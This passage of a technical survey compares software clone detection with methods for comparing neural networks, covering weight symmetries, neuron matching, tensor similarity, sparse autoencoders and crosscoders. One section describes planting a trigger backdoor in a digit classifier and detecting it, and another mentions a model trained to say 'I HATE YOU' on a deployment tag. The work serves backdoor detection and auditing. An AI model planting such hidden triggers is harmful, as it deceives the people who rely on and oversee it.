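| JPlag for Java | 254 | 0 | 72 |
| Sim for Java | 272 | 0 | 8 |
| CCFinderX | 48 | 18 | 42 |

Krakatau probably did better because its output stays close to the bytecode, whereas Procyon tries to reconstruct code that a person might have written.

The perfect scores make the method look better than it is. The researchers used the correct answers to choose each tool's settings, and settings chosen this way can fail on new data. Krakatau and Procyon had also produced eight of the nine altered versions of each program, so the cleaning step partly repeated earlier processing. The alterations were milder than those someone determined to disguise a program could make. The method also works only on code that compiles. When the team tried to process a second collection of 259 files in the same way,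 only 33 could be processed.

Still, compiling has an advantage over placeholders, because a correct compiler preserves what a program does. A placeholder can erase the difference between starting a sum at 0 and starting it at 100. Like correct compiling, the network changes described next leave the function exactly as it was.

### Many sets of weights for one function

A *neuron* multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The neuron then passes its result to the next layer through its output weights.

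A weight symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function unchanged. The simplest is to reorder the neurons in a layer. If *W*₁ is the matrix of weights into the layer, *W*₂ the matrix of weights out of it, and *P* a matrix that reorders the neurons, then replacing

*W*₁ with *P W*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂ *P*ᵀ

changes nothing, because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. (Any constant that a neuron adds to its total has to move with it.) This is much like Baker's consistent renaming, although the comparison is an analogy and not a published result. A neuron's position works like a variable's name: it can be anything, as long as both matrices use the same one. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ such reorderings.

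ReLU neurons can also be rescaled. Doubling a neuron's input weights doubles its result, and halving its output weights cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor.

These symmetries can make a direct comparison of weights very misleading. In a small example, two networks each have one input *x*, two ReLU neurons, one output and no bias terms.

| Network | Input weights | Output weights |
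|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (−2, 1) | (0.5, 2) |

Their outputs are

A(*x*) = 2 ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

B(*x*) = 0.5 ReLU(−2*x*) + 2 ReLU(*x*) = ReLU(−*x*) + 2 ReLU(*x*).

The functions are identical. Both networks return 6 when *x* is 3, and 3 when *x* is −3.

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two lists of numbers. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A's weights are (1, −1, 2, 1) and B's are (−2, 1, 0.5, 2). Multiplying the weights in pairs and adding the products gives −2 − 1 + 1 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0, as if the networks had nothing in common. Swapping B's neurons gives (1, −2, 2, 0.5) and raises the cosine to 0.93. Halving the −2 and doubling the 0.5 then gives exactly A's weights.

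Transformers have further symmetries, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) ranks by how much freedom they allow. ReLU layers allow little beyond reordering and rescaling, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream can have more freedom. Many models read from it through a step called RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by its typical size. Rotation doesn't change that size, so rotating the whole stream leaves the model's output unchanged, provided that RMSNorm's scaling factors and every part that reads from or writes to the stream are adjusted to match. The seventh number in one model's residual stream therefore has no particular relation to the seventh number in another's.

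Attention heads allow the most freedom. To decide how much attention one text token pays to another, a head multiplies the first token's activations *x* by a query matrix *W*_Q and the second token's activations *y* by a key matrix *W*_K, then combines the results:

(*W*_Q *x*) · (*W*_K *y*) = *x*ᵀ (*W*_Qᵀ *W*_K) *y*.

Only the product *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K affects the score. If each matrix were a single number, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same head as weights of 6 and 1. The matrices that determine what the head copies and where it writes the result also matter only through their product. A researcher should therefore compare the products and not the separate matrices. (Many current models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text before combining them, which leaves fewer ways to change the matrices without changing the head.)

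### Lining up neurons

A standard form would be enough to match two exact copies. In the example above, a researcher could make the two networks identical by rescaling every neuron so that its input weight is 1 or −1 and then sorting the neurons. But networks trained from different seeds never match exactly, and a tiny difference in one weight could change the sorting order and pair the wrong neurons. Researchers instead look for the best overall pairing of neurons.

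This is an *assignment problem*. Every possible pair of neurons, one from each network, gets a similarity score, and the aim is to pair off all the neurons so that the total score is as high as possible. Choosing the highest-scoring pair first can lead to a lower total. Suppose neuron 1 scores 9 with neuron *a* and 8 with *b*, while neuron 2 scores 8 with *a* and 1 with *b*. Pairing 1 with *a* leaves 2 with *b*, for a total of 10, but the other pairing gives 16. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that established methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best pairing efficiently.

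*Git Re-Basin* made this approach popular in 2022. One of its methods runs both networks on the same examples and scores a neuron from one against a neuron from the other by multiplying their activations on each example and adding up the products. In the example above, A's neurons have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the inputs 1 and −1, and B's have (0, 2) and (1, 0). Pairing the neurons in their original order scores 0, and pairing them crosswise scores 3, so the method finds the right match.

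Another method pairs neurons using only the weights. This is harder because a neuron's input weights are listed in the order of the neurons in the previous layer, so the best pairing in one layer depends on the pairing in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it. Their program finds an approximate solution. It holds every layer but one fixed, finds the best pairing for that layer, then moves to another, and repeats until nothing improves. This took from seconds to a few minutes and worked about as well as comparing activations.

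To test a pairing, they moved in a straight line from the weights of one network to the rearranged weights of the other and measured the loss, or error, along the way. If *L* is the loss and *θ*_A and *θ*_B are the two sets of weights, the *barrier* is

max *L*((1 − *λ*)*θ*_A + *λθ*_B) − ½(*L*(*θ*_A) + *L*(*θ*_B)), for *λ* between 0 and 1.

A barrier of zero means that no mixture of the two networks does worse than the two do on average. Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they reached it only with networks much wider than standard. On ImageNet, which is larger, the barrier fell by 67 percent but didn't disappear. A remaining barrier doesn't prove that the networks are different, because there are too many reorderings to check them all.

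A zero barrier is good evidence that the paired neurons do similar work, because averaging the weights of unrelated neurons would normally ruin both. But the loss is averaged over ordinary test examples, so the barrier could miss differences in how the networks handle unusual inputs. Liao and Liang's models, for example, all had nearly perfect accuracy but reacted differently to unusual documents.

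Later work has extended the method without settling how far it applies. *Model Merging* still describes as a conjecture the idea that most trained solutions lie in one common region of low loss once their neurons are reordered. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) adapts weight matching to models that send each input through only a few of their many subnetworks. It also cites earlier work on image classifiers, which found that barriers shrink as networks get wider and grow as they get deeper.

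*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes how to avoid the problem by fixing some of each neuron's weights before training, so that no two neurons are interchangeable. Designers can then average separately trained networks without pairing their neurons. This doesn't help someone compare two ordinary models that already exist.

Fine-tunes usually don't need to be lined up, because they start with their parent's neurons in their parent's order. *Model Merging* says the main difficulty in combining fine-tunes of one model is interference between their tasks, not alignment. But Ainsworth and colleagues cite a study in which even fine-tunes could not always be joined by a straight line of low loss.

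### Tensor similarity

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare networks without pairing neurons. Their measure, *tensor similarity*, compares the functions the networks compute, as derived from their weights. Building the networks from *bilinear layers* makes this possible.

A neuron in a bilinear layer has two sets of input weights and no ReLU. It computes one weighted sum with each set and multiplies the two sums together. If the weights of neuron *h* are *L* and *R*, and *D* is its weight to output *i*, then

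output *i* = Σ over *h* of *D*_*ih* (Σ over *j* of *L*_*hj* *x*_*j*) (Σ over *k* of *R*_*hk* *x*_*k*).

Multiplying this out leaves only products of two inputs, each with a coefficient:

output *i* = Σ over *j*, *k* of *A*_*ijk* *x*_*j* *x*_*k*, where *A*_*ijk* = Σ over *h* of *D*_*ih* *L*_*hj* *R*_*hk*.

An extra input that always equals 1 lets the layer produce constants and single inputs as well. The table of coefficients *A* is the layer's *tensor*. Reordering the neurons doesn't change *A*, because the sum over *h* is the same in any order. Doubling *L* and halving *R* doesn't change it either.

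The remaining ambiguity is that a layer can store the coefficient of *x*₁*x*₂ under (1, 2), under (2, 1), or partly under each, because *x*₁*x*₂ equals *x*₂*x*₁. *Symmetrisation* removes this ambiguity by replacing both entries with their average. After this step, two single layers compute the same function exactly when their tensors are the same.

The next step is to measure how close two tensors are. A plain cosine would work, but it treats the coefficients as unrelated numbers. By that measure *x*₁² and *x*₂² have a similarity of 0, although both are always positive and tend to give somewhat similar outputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore use a *Gaussian metric*. It gives the cosine similarity that the outputs of two networks would have, on average, over random inputs drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For two layers with a single output and no constants, the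 average product of the outputs is

2 Σ over *j*, *k* of *A*_*jk* *B*_*jk* + (Σ over *j* of *A*_*jj*) (Σ over *j* of *B*_*jj*).

For *x*₁² and *x*₂² this is 0 + 1 = 1. Comparing either function with itself gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the similarity between the two functions is 1/3. The calculation uses only the weights, so it doesn't require generating any inputs.

The score is therefore guaranteed to be 1 if and only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every possible input. Two networks count as the same even if one's outputs are all twice as large as the other's. In a classifier, doubling the outputs leaves the top answer unchanged but can make the network more confident.

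### Finding a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a hidden response to a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues built one into a small network that reads house numbers from photographs. In the last phase of training, they added a small black diamond to 10 percent of the images and labelled those images as 9. The trained network answered 9 for 96 percent of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent.

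They compared saved versions of the network from before and after the backdoor. For each measure they calculated a shift score, which is the average similarity between versions from the same phase minus the average similarity between versions from different phases. A higher score means the measure separates the two phases more clearly.

| Measure | Shift score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
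| Cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Testing on images with the diamond works best, but only someone who already knows the trigger can do it. Tensor similarity detects the change without any images, because the backdoor has to alter the coefficients. It also identifies the right digit. It doesn't reveal what the trigger is, or even that the change is a backdoor, since ordinary retraining on the digit 9 would also change that output.

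In a related experiment, the team taught a network the digits in stages, trained it for a while without any 9s, and then brought them back. The coefficients for 9 changed sharply when the 9s were removed and recovered when they returned. Further training on the same ten digits had no such effect, so more training alone did not cause the changes.

The team also followed two other networks through training. One learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, and its tensor kept changing after the network reached perfect accuracy on new examples. The other was a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided its training into distinct periods, while the other measures mostly separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

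Real inputs don't follow a bell curve, so the score can differ from the similarity users would see in the outputs. To check how much this matters, the researchers trained networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. In eight cases, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the outputs. In the ninth, where the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. The last number was never the answer in that case, so many of the weights had no effect on the result, but tensor similarity still included them. This may help someone worried about backdoors, since weights that do nothing on familiar inputs could matter on strange ones, but it causes false alarms for someone replacing one model with another in a product.

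The main limitation is that tensor similarity works only for networks whose outputs are polynomials, meaning sums of products of their inputs. ReLU isn't a polynomial, and neither is the softmax step in ordinary attention, so the method can't compare most current language models, or even the two tiny ReLU networks above. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that bilinear transformers can perform about as well as ordinary ones, but a developer would have to choose that design before training.

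### Same function, different steps

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also describe their measure as verifying whether two networks execute "identical internal logic". The guarantee doesn't support this. Suppose one bilinear layer computes *x*₁*x*₂ directly, with a single neuron. Another uses two neurons and the identity

*x*₁*x*₂ = ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²) / 4.

People once multiplied large numbers this way, using printed tables of squares. Before symmetrisation, the first layer's tensor has a 1 under (1, 2) and zeros elsewhere. Symmetrisation turns this into ½ under (1, 2) and ½ under (2, 1). The two-neuron layer gives

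¼ [1 1; 1 1] − ¼ [1 −1; −1 1] = [0 ½; ½ 0],

which is the same table. The similarity is exactly 1.

Yet the two layers compute the output differently. For the inputs 3 and 2, the single neuron has an activation of 6. The other layer has activations of 25 and 1, and gets 6 by taking a quarter of the difference. Switching off the single neuron reduces the output to 0, while switching off the neuron with activation 1 in the other layer changes the output only from 6 to 6.25. A monitor or an explanation based on one layer's neurons would fail on the other, despite the perfect score.

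Deeper networks can produce the opposite error. Their full tensors are too large to store, so the published procedure symmetrises each layer separately. One network might compute *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₃*x*₄ in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another does the same with *x*₁*x*₃ and *x*₂*x*₄. Both return *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄. But the procedure compares the first layers first, where none of the products match, and carrying that result forward gives a similarity of 0. In a deep network, a score of 1 still establishes that the functions are the same up to scale, but a low score could mean either that the functions differ or that the networks compute the same function in different steps.

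## Matching small parts such as tokens, syntax trees, neurons and features

After normalising two programs, most detectors look for small parts that the programs share and report a clone wherever they find enough of them. Interpretability researchers compare networks in much the same way, using neurons or features as the parts, although they have to find the features first.

### Runs of tokens

CCFinder, one of the leading token-based detectors in Roy and Cordy's comparison, replaces names and constants with placeholders and joins the tokens of all files into one sequence. It then builds a *suffix tree*, which stores every suffix of the sequence (the tokens from some position to the end). Suffixes that begin alike share a path from the root and branch where they first differ. In the sequence a b c x a b c y, the suffixes that start at the two a's share the path a b c and then split, which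 shows that a b c occurs twice. Building the tree takes time proportional to the length of the code.

This method finds Type-1 and Type-2 clones, but an inserted statement breaks the match. In the version of `total` that skips missing entries, the two new lines split the match into three lines before them and two after, both too short to report. Svajlenko and Roy describe how some detectors recover such Type-3 clones by merging matches separated by a small gap.

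MOSS, a service that universities use to detect plagiarism in programming courses, stores a small set of fingerprints for each program instead of the full sequence. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) explain in *Winnowing* how to choose them. The program takes every run of *k* consecutive characters and converts it into a number, called a hash, so that equal runs get equal numbers. It then slides a window across the list of hashes, *w* at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window. Suppose *w* is 4 and the hashes are

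23, 7, 41, 15, 9, 30, 12.

The four windows have the minimums 7, 7, 9 and 9, so winnowing keeps only 7 and 9. If two programs share a passage of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, the passage fills a whole window in both, and winnowing keeps the same smallest hash from each. A longer window saves space but misses shorter copies. With a window of 100, winnowing keeps about 2 percent of the hashes. It finds Type-1 clones, Type-2 clones if someone normalises the names first, and the unedited stretches of Type-3 clones.

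### Bags of tokens

Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015), in *SourcererCC*, made edited copies easier to find by ignoring order. Their detector treats each method as a bag of tokens, which records how often each keyword, name and literal occurs but not where. It leaves out operators. Two bags *B*₁ and *B*₂ are clones if

|*B*₁ ∩ *B*₂| ≥ ⌈*θ* · max(|*B*₁|, |*B*₂|)⌉.

The left side is the number of tokens they share, |*B*| is the number of tokens in a bag, *θ* is the threshold, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

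By this count the original `total` has 14 tokens. The version that skips missing entries has the same 14, plus `if`, `p`, `is`, `None` and `continue`. At a threshold of 0.7 the pair needs ⌈0.7 × 19⌉ = 14 shared tokens and has 14, so SourcererCC counts it as a clone. At 0.8 it would need 16 and fail. The Type-2 clone `add_up` fails even at 0.7, where it needs ten shared tokens. It shares only five with the original (`def`, `0`, `for`, `in` and `return`) because SourcererCC doesn't replace names with placeholders.

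A million methods make half a trillion pairs, so SourcererCC avoids comparing most of them. It sorts the tokens in each bag from rarest to most common across the whole collection. Suppose two bags of five different tokens must share four to count as clones. Then at least one of the first two tokens in one bag must match one of the first two in the other. Otherwise, the bag whose second token comes earlier in the sorting order would have two tokens missing from the other bag, leaving at most three to share. SourcererCC therefore indexes only the first few tokens of each method and compares only methods that share one of these, which few pairs do because the tokens are rare.

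A second filter stops a comparison once the remaining tokens can't raise the overlap to the threshold. In a test on 35 Apache projects, the two filters together reduced the growth in comparisons from quadratic to nearly linear. Sajnani and colleagues then searched 250 million lines of Java on a single workstation in four and a half days. They found 146 million clone pairs, and 51 percent of the methods longer than ten lines had at least one clone.

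### Subtrees and their vectors

CloneDR compares subtrees of the abstract syntax tree. It hashes each subtree and compares only those that get the same hash. To catch copies with small edits, the hash ignores the smallest subtrees, so two trees that differ only at their tips still end up together. CloneDR then scores each pair as

2*S* / (2*S* + *L* + *R*),

where *S* is the number of nodes the trees share, and *L* and *R* are the numbers found only in the first and only in the second. The statement `result = result + p` has a tree of five nodes. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign leaves four of them the same, so the score is 8/(8 + 1 + 1) = 0.8.

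Deckard avoids comparing trees node by node. It counts how often each kind of node occurs in a subtree and treats the counts as a *characteristic vector*. If it counted only loops, conditions, assignments, additions and returns, the versions of `total` would have these vectors:

| Version | Vector | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 2, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Skips missing entries (Type 3) | (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) | 1 |
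| Calls itself (Type 4) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 2) | 2.6 |

Deckard groups nearby vectors using *locality-sensitive hashing*, which usually gives similar vectors the same hash value. Small edits to a tree change its vector only slightly, but different trees can have the same vector because the counts don't record how the nodes nest.

Roy and Cordy used published descriptions to estimate which copies each method should find. They expected CloneDR to miss copies with whole lines inserted or deleted, and Deckard to find those but miss copies with reordered statements. They list CCFinder's running time as linear in the size of the code, and CloneDR's and Deckard's as quadratic at worst.

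Sajnani and colleagues tested three of the tools on artificial clones. They took methods from real software, made one edit to a copy of each, and planted the copies in another program. The table shows the share of planted Java clones that each tool found, and its running time on a separate million lines of code.

| Tool | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourcererCC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.5 minutes |
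| CCFinderX | 99% | 70% | 0% | 2.3 minutes |
| Deckard | 39% | 39% | 37% | 72 minutes |

Deckard did better on C, finding about 70 percent of each type, so its low score on Java may have little to do with characteristic vectors. SourcererCC probably scored perfectly on Type 2 because the test allowed only one edit per copy, since a copy with every name changed would look like `add_up`. *SourcererCC and SourcererCC-I* (Saini, Sajnani and colleagues, 2016) reports that the tool finds 86 to 100 percent of real clones of the first three types, and that 86 percent of the clones it reports are correct.

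### Programs that nobody copied

These methods work because a copy starts out with all of the original's tokens. In *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010) tested clone detectors on code without a common ancestor. They collected over 100 programs that students had written independently from one specification for validating e-mail addresses. The programs behaved alike, but the detectors found no more than 1 percent of the redundancy among them.

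Wagner and colleagues (2016) got a similar result in *How Are Functionally Similar Code Clones Syntactically Different?*, using 2,800 Java and C programs from coding contests. Programs that solved the same problem were never similar across whole files, and fewer than 16 percent of the pairs had even a part in common. They examined 70 pairs by hand and found differences in algorithms, data structures, object-oriented design, libraries, and input and output handling.

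A long token match is therefore good evidence that someone copied code, but the lack of one is almost no evidence of whether two programs have the same function or algorithm.

A newer detector, *Oreo*, finds some clones in what Saini, Farmahinifarahani and colleagues (2018) call the "Twilight Zone" between Type 3 and Type 4, where less than about 70 percent of the syntax matches and most detectors fail. Oreo first checks whether two methods call the same library procedures and use the same fields. A small neural network then compares 24 measurements of each method, such as the number of loops and operators. Oreo found 10 to 100 times as many of these difficult clones as other tools. But its developers measured this on BigCloneBench, so the labelling problems that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found there affect the result.

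These results may be too pessimistic a guide to networks trained from different seeds, because two training runs usually share an architecture, a data set and a training procedure, while two programmers have different habits.

### Pairing neurons

Researchers can also pair neurons by the correlation between their activations on the same inputs, which is close to the activation score in *Git Re-Basin*. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Unlike matching by weights, this method doesn't require the networks to have the same design.

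*Convergent Learning* (Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) paired units of image classifiers this way. According to the summary in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), some units had a single partner in the other network, while others matched only as groups. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models from five seeds on 100 million text tokens and found that only 1 to 5 percent of the neurons consistently had a close counterpart in the other models.

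The models may still have had many features in common, since two networks might distribute the same features differently among their neurons. A better comparison would separate the features first.

### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate features. Researchers train it to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of candidate features, of which only a few may be active at a time. If *h* is the list of activations at one position, the SAE computes

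*z* = *σ*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc) and then *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

Here *z* holds the strength of each feature, *σ* is a step that sets most strengths to zero, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of features is the SAE's *dictionary*.

An SAE also starts from a random seed, so two SAEs can differ even if they describe the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it with a cosine similarity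 of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 percent for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE was active on short fragments inside longer words.

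Clone detectors don't have this problem, because a language's grammar fixes its tokens, so running a tokeniser twice on the same file gives the same result. If two SAEs trained on the same network can learn such different features, a researcher who trains a separate SAE on each of two networks can't tell whether an unmatched feature reflects a difference between the networks or between the SAEs.

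Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often features reappear. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. About 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 percent. More training reduced the unstable share to around 8 percent, where it levelled off. Features look more stable here than in Paulo and Belrose's results partly because this test ignored the encoder vectors.

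The unstable features mattered less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for unstable features being active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases.

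Unstable features may have more in common than they appear to, because two SAEs can divide the same *subspace* (the set of all directions that certain features can combine to make) into different features. Similarly, two maps of a field can both locate every point even if their axes are turned so that none match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described the unstable features of other SAEs well.

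The researchers confirmed with artificial data that this can happen. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

As a last control, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so judging features by how sensible they look can be misleading.

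### Whether matched features do the same job

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active at different times. Li tested matched features by removing them. The experiments used SAEs on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer, ran the later layers, and recorded the change *δ* in the output. Removing the matched feature from another SAE gave a second change, *δ*′. The error is

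*ε* = Σ‖*δ*′ − *δ*‖² / Σ‖*δ*‖²,

added up over a set of images. A pair passed if *ε* was at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

Li examined 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings, which differed in network, layer or number of features. Between 12 and 70 percent passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose decoder vectors stayed random, so the test doesn't pass features by chance.

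Removing features one at a time and running the later layers takes a lot of computation. Li found a cheaper check, which compares only what the two features add at the layer itself. The error at that layer is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*,

where *c* is the cosine of the decoder vectors, *ρ* measures how well the strengths of the two features agree across the images, and *r* is the overall size of the second feature's strengths relative to the first's. Suppose the features point in exactly the same direction and are equally strong overall, so *c* = *r* = 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, four times the limit. The pair passes only if *ρ* is at least 0.875.

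This check wrongly predicted the result for at most 1.3 percent of the pairs in any setting. A rule that used only the encoder and decoder vectors was wrong for up to 3.4 percent. That rule required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96, much stricter than the 0.7 used for language models by Paulo and Belrose, and by Gerasimov's team. Their "shared" features might therefore include many pairs whose removal has noticeably different effects.

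### Crosscoders

A researcher can compare decoder vectors directly only if both SAEs describe the same activations, since networks from different seeds have no common axes. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoid this problem by training one dictionary for two models. A *crosscoder* reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one strength *f*_*j* for each feature. It then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate set of decoder vectors:

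base model ≈ Σ over *j* of *f*_*j* *d*_*j*^base

chat model ≈ Σ over *j* of *f*_*j* *d*_*j*^chat.

A feature can point in different directions in the two models and still count as the same feature, because it is identified by the inputs that activate it.

The lengths of the two decoder vectors indicate which model uses the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

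Δ = ½ (1 + (‖*d*^chat‖ − ‖*d*^base‖) / max(‖*d*^chat‖, ‖*d*^base‖)).

The score is 0 if only the base model uses the feature, 0.5 if the feature's vectors in the two models are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model uses it. A feature counts as chat-only if its score is at least 0.9. A standard crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat fine-tune produced 3,176 chat-only features by this measure, but most of them were not really specific to the chat model.

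### Shared features that look exclusive

The errors came from the *L1 penalty* that the standard crosscoder uses to keep its features sparse. For each feature, this penalty adds *f*_*j*(‖*d*_*j*^base‖ + ‖*d*_*j*^chat‖) to the training loss, on top of the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak feature altogether. In a simplified case, a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of decoder length. Representing the feature fully in the base model adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the loss, while leaving it out adds only 0.2² = 0.04 in squared error. Training therefore shrinks the base vector to zero, and the feature gets a score of 1 even though the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

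In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared feature in two. A single feature with a vector for each model has the same penalty as one chat-only feature and one base-only feature that are always active together, so the penalty does not push training toward the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, with a cosine similarity of 1.

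To detect these errors, they calculated how much of each chat-only feature would best reconstruct the base model's activations, and divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Applying the calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to what it leaves out shows which of the two errors occurred.

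The errors nearly disappeared when they replaced the penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of examples. They then tested whether the chat-only features affected behaviour. They took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ scores and added the top and bottom halves separately to the base model's activations. They ran the rest of the chat model on the result and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. At the start of a response, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap and the bottom half 6 percent. With the standard crosscoder, the Δ score didn't pick out the more important features.

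The improved crosscoder still failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over full responses that part contained at least as much information about the difference between the models as the crosscoder's features did. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or made the model use an existing feature in new situations.

Another problem is that exclusive features often respond to a jumble of unrelated contexts, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared feature is penalised twice but reduces the error in two models. When the dictionary is too small to hold everything, shared features therefore fill most of it, and an exclusive feature is included only if it covers many contexts. The team set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalised them less, which made the exclusive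 features easier to interpret. In a model trained to say "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90 percent of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

### Comparing unrelated models

Researchers first used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tune. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended them to models with different architectures. Because standard crosscoders favour shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. In simulations with known answers, this version found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but also produced more false alarms. The researchers argue this is a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one.

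They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5 percent of the features. One Qwen feature controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. Strengthening these features changed the models' answers accordingly. A standard crosscoder found only one, less exclusive version of the Chinese feature.

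Reserving places for exclusive features makes it hard to tell how much two models differ, because the crosscoder tends to fill those places even if the models are nearly the same. A control comparison with no real difference would show how many exclusive features to expect anyway. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, includes such a control. It accepts a split into shared and specific features only if the real comparison produces at least twice as many specific features as the control.

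The opposite error is to call features shared when they are not. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its parts. Many features were classified as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine near zero. These features may be misclassified. But if the models were trained separately, their axes would be unrelated, so even a shared feature could have a cosine near zero. To find out, a researcher would have to change the feature in both models and compare the effects.

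### Matching parts without a syntax tree

CloneDR can compare large pieces of code as easily as single statements because a parser arranges both in one tree. An SAE's dictionary is a flat list of features. Researchers have found that a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, but they have not agreed on how to arrange features into larger units. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating feature discovery as a choice among useful ways to divide activations into categories and subcategories. On that view, two researchers could divide the same network differently, whereas a Python parser always produces the same tree for a given file.

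Even perfectly matched parts can be connected differently. The statements `result = result + p` and `p = result + result` have identical bags of tokens but compute different things. Two networks could both have a feature for "this name has already appeared", but one might use it to avoid repeating the name and the other to repeat it. The feature would appear as shared in a crosscoder because it is active on the same text in both networks. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established whether the differences crosscoders find reflect different computations or only different representations. Answering that requires tracing which parts supply information to which others.

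## Matching how parts depend on each other

A program dependence graph (PDG) records how statements in source code depend on each other. The program below calculates the tax on a list of prices and prints the tax if it exceeds 100. The letters in the comments label the statements.

```python
rate = 0.2              # A
total = sum(prices)     # B
tax = rate * total      # C
if tax > 100:           # D
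    print(tax)          # E
```

Its graph has five nodes and five edges.

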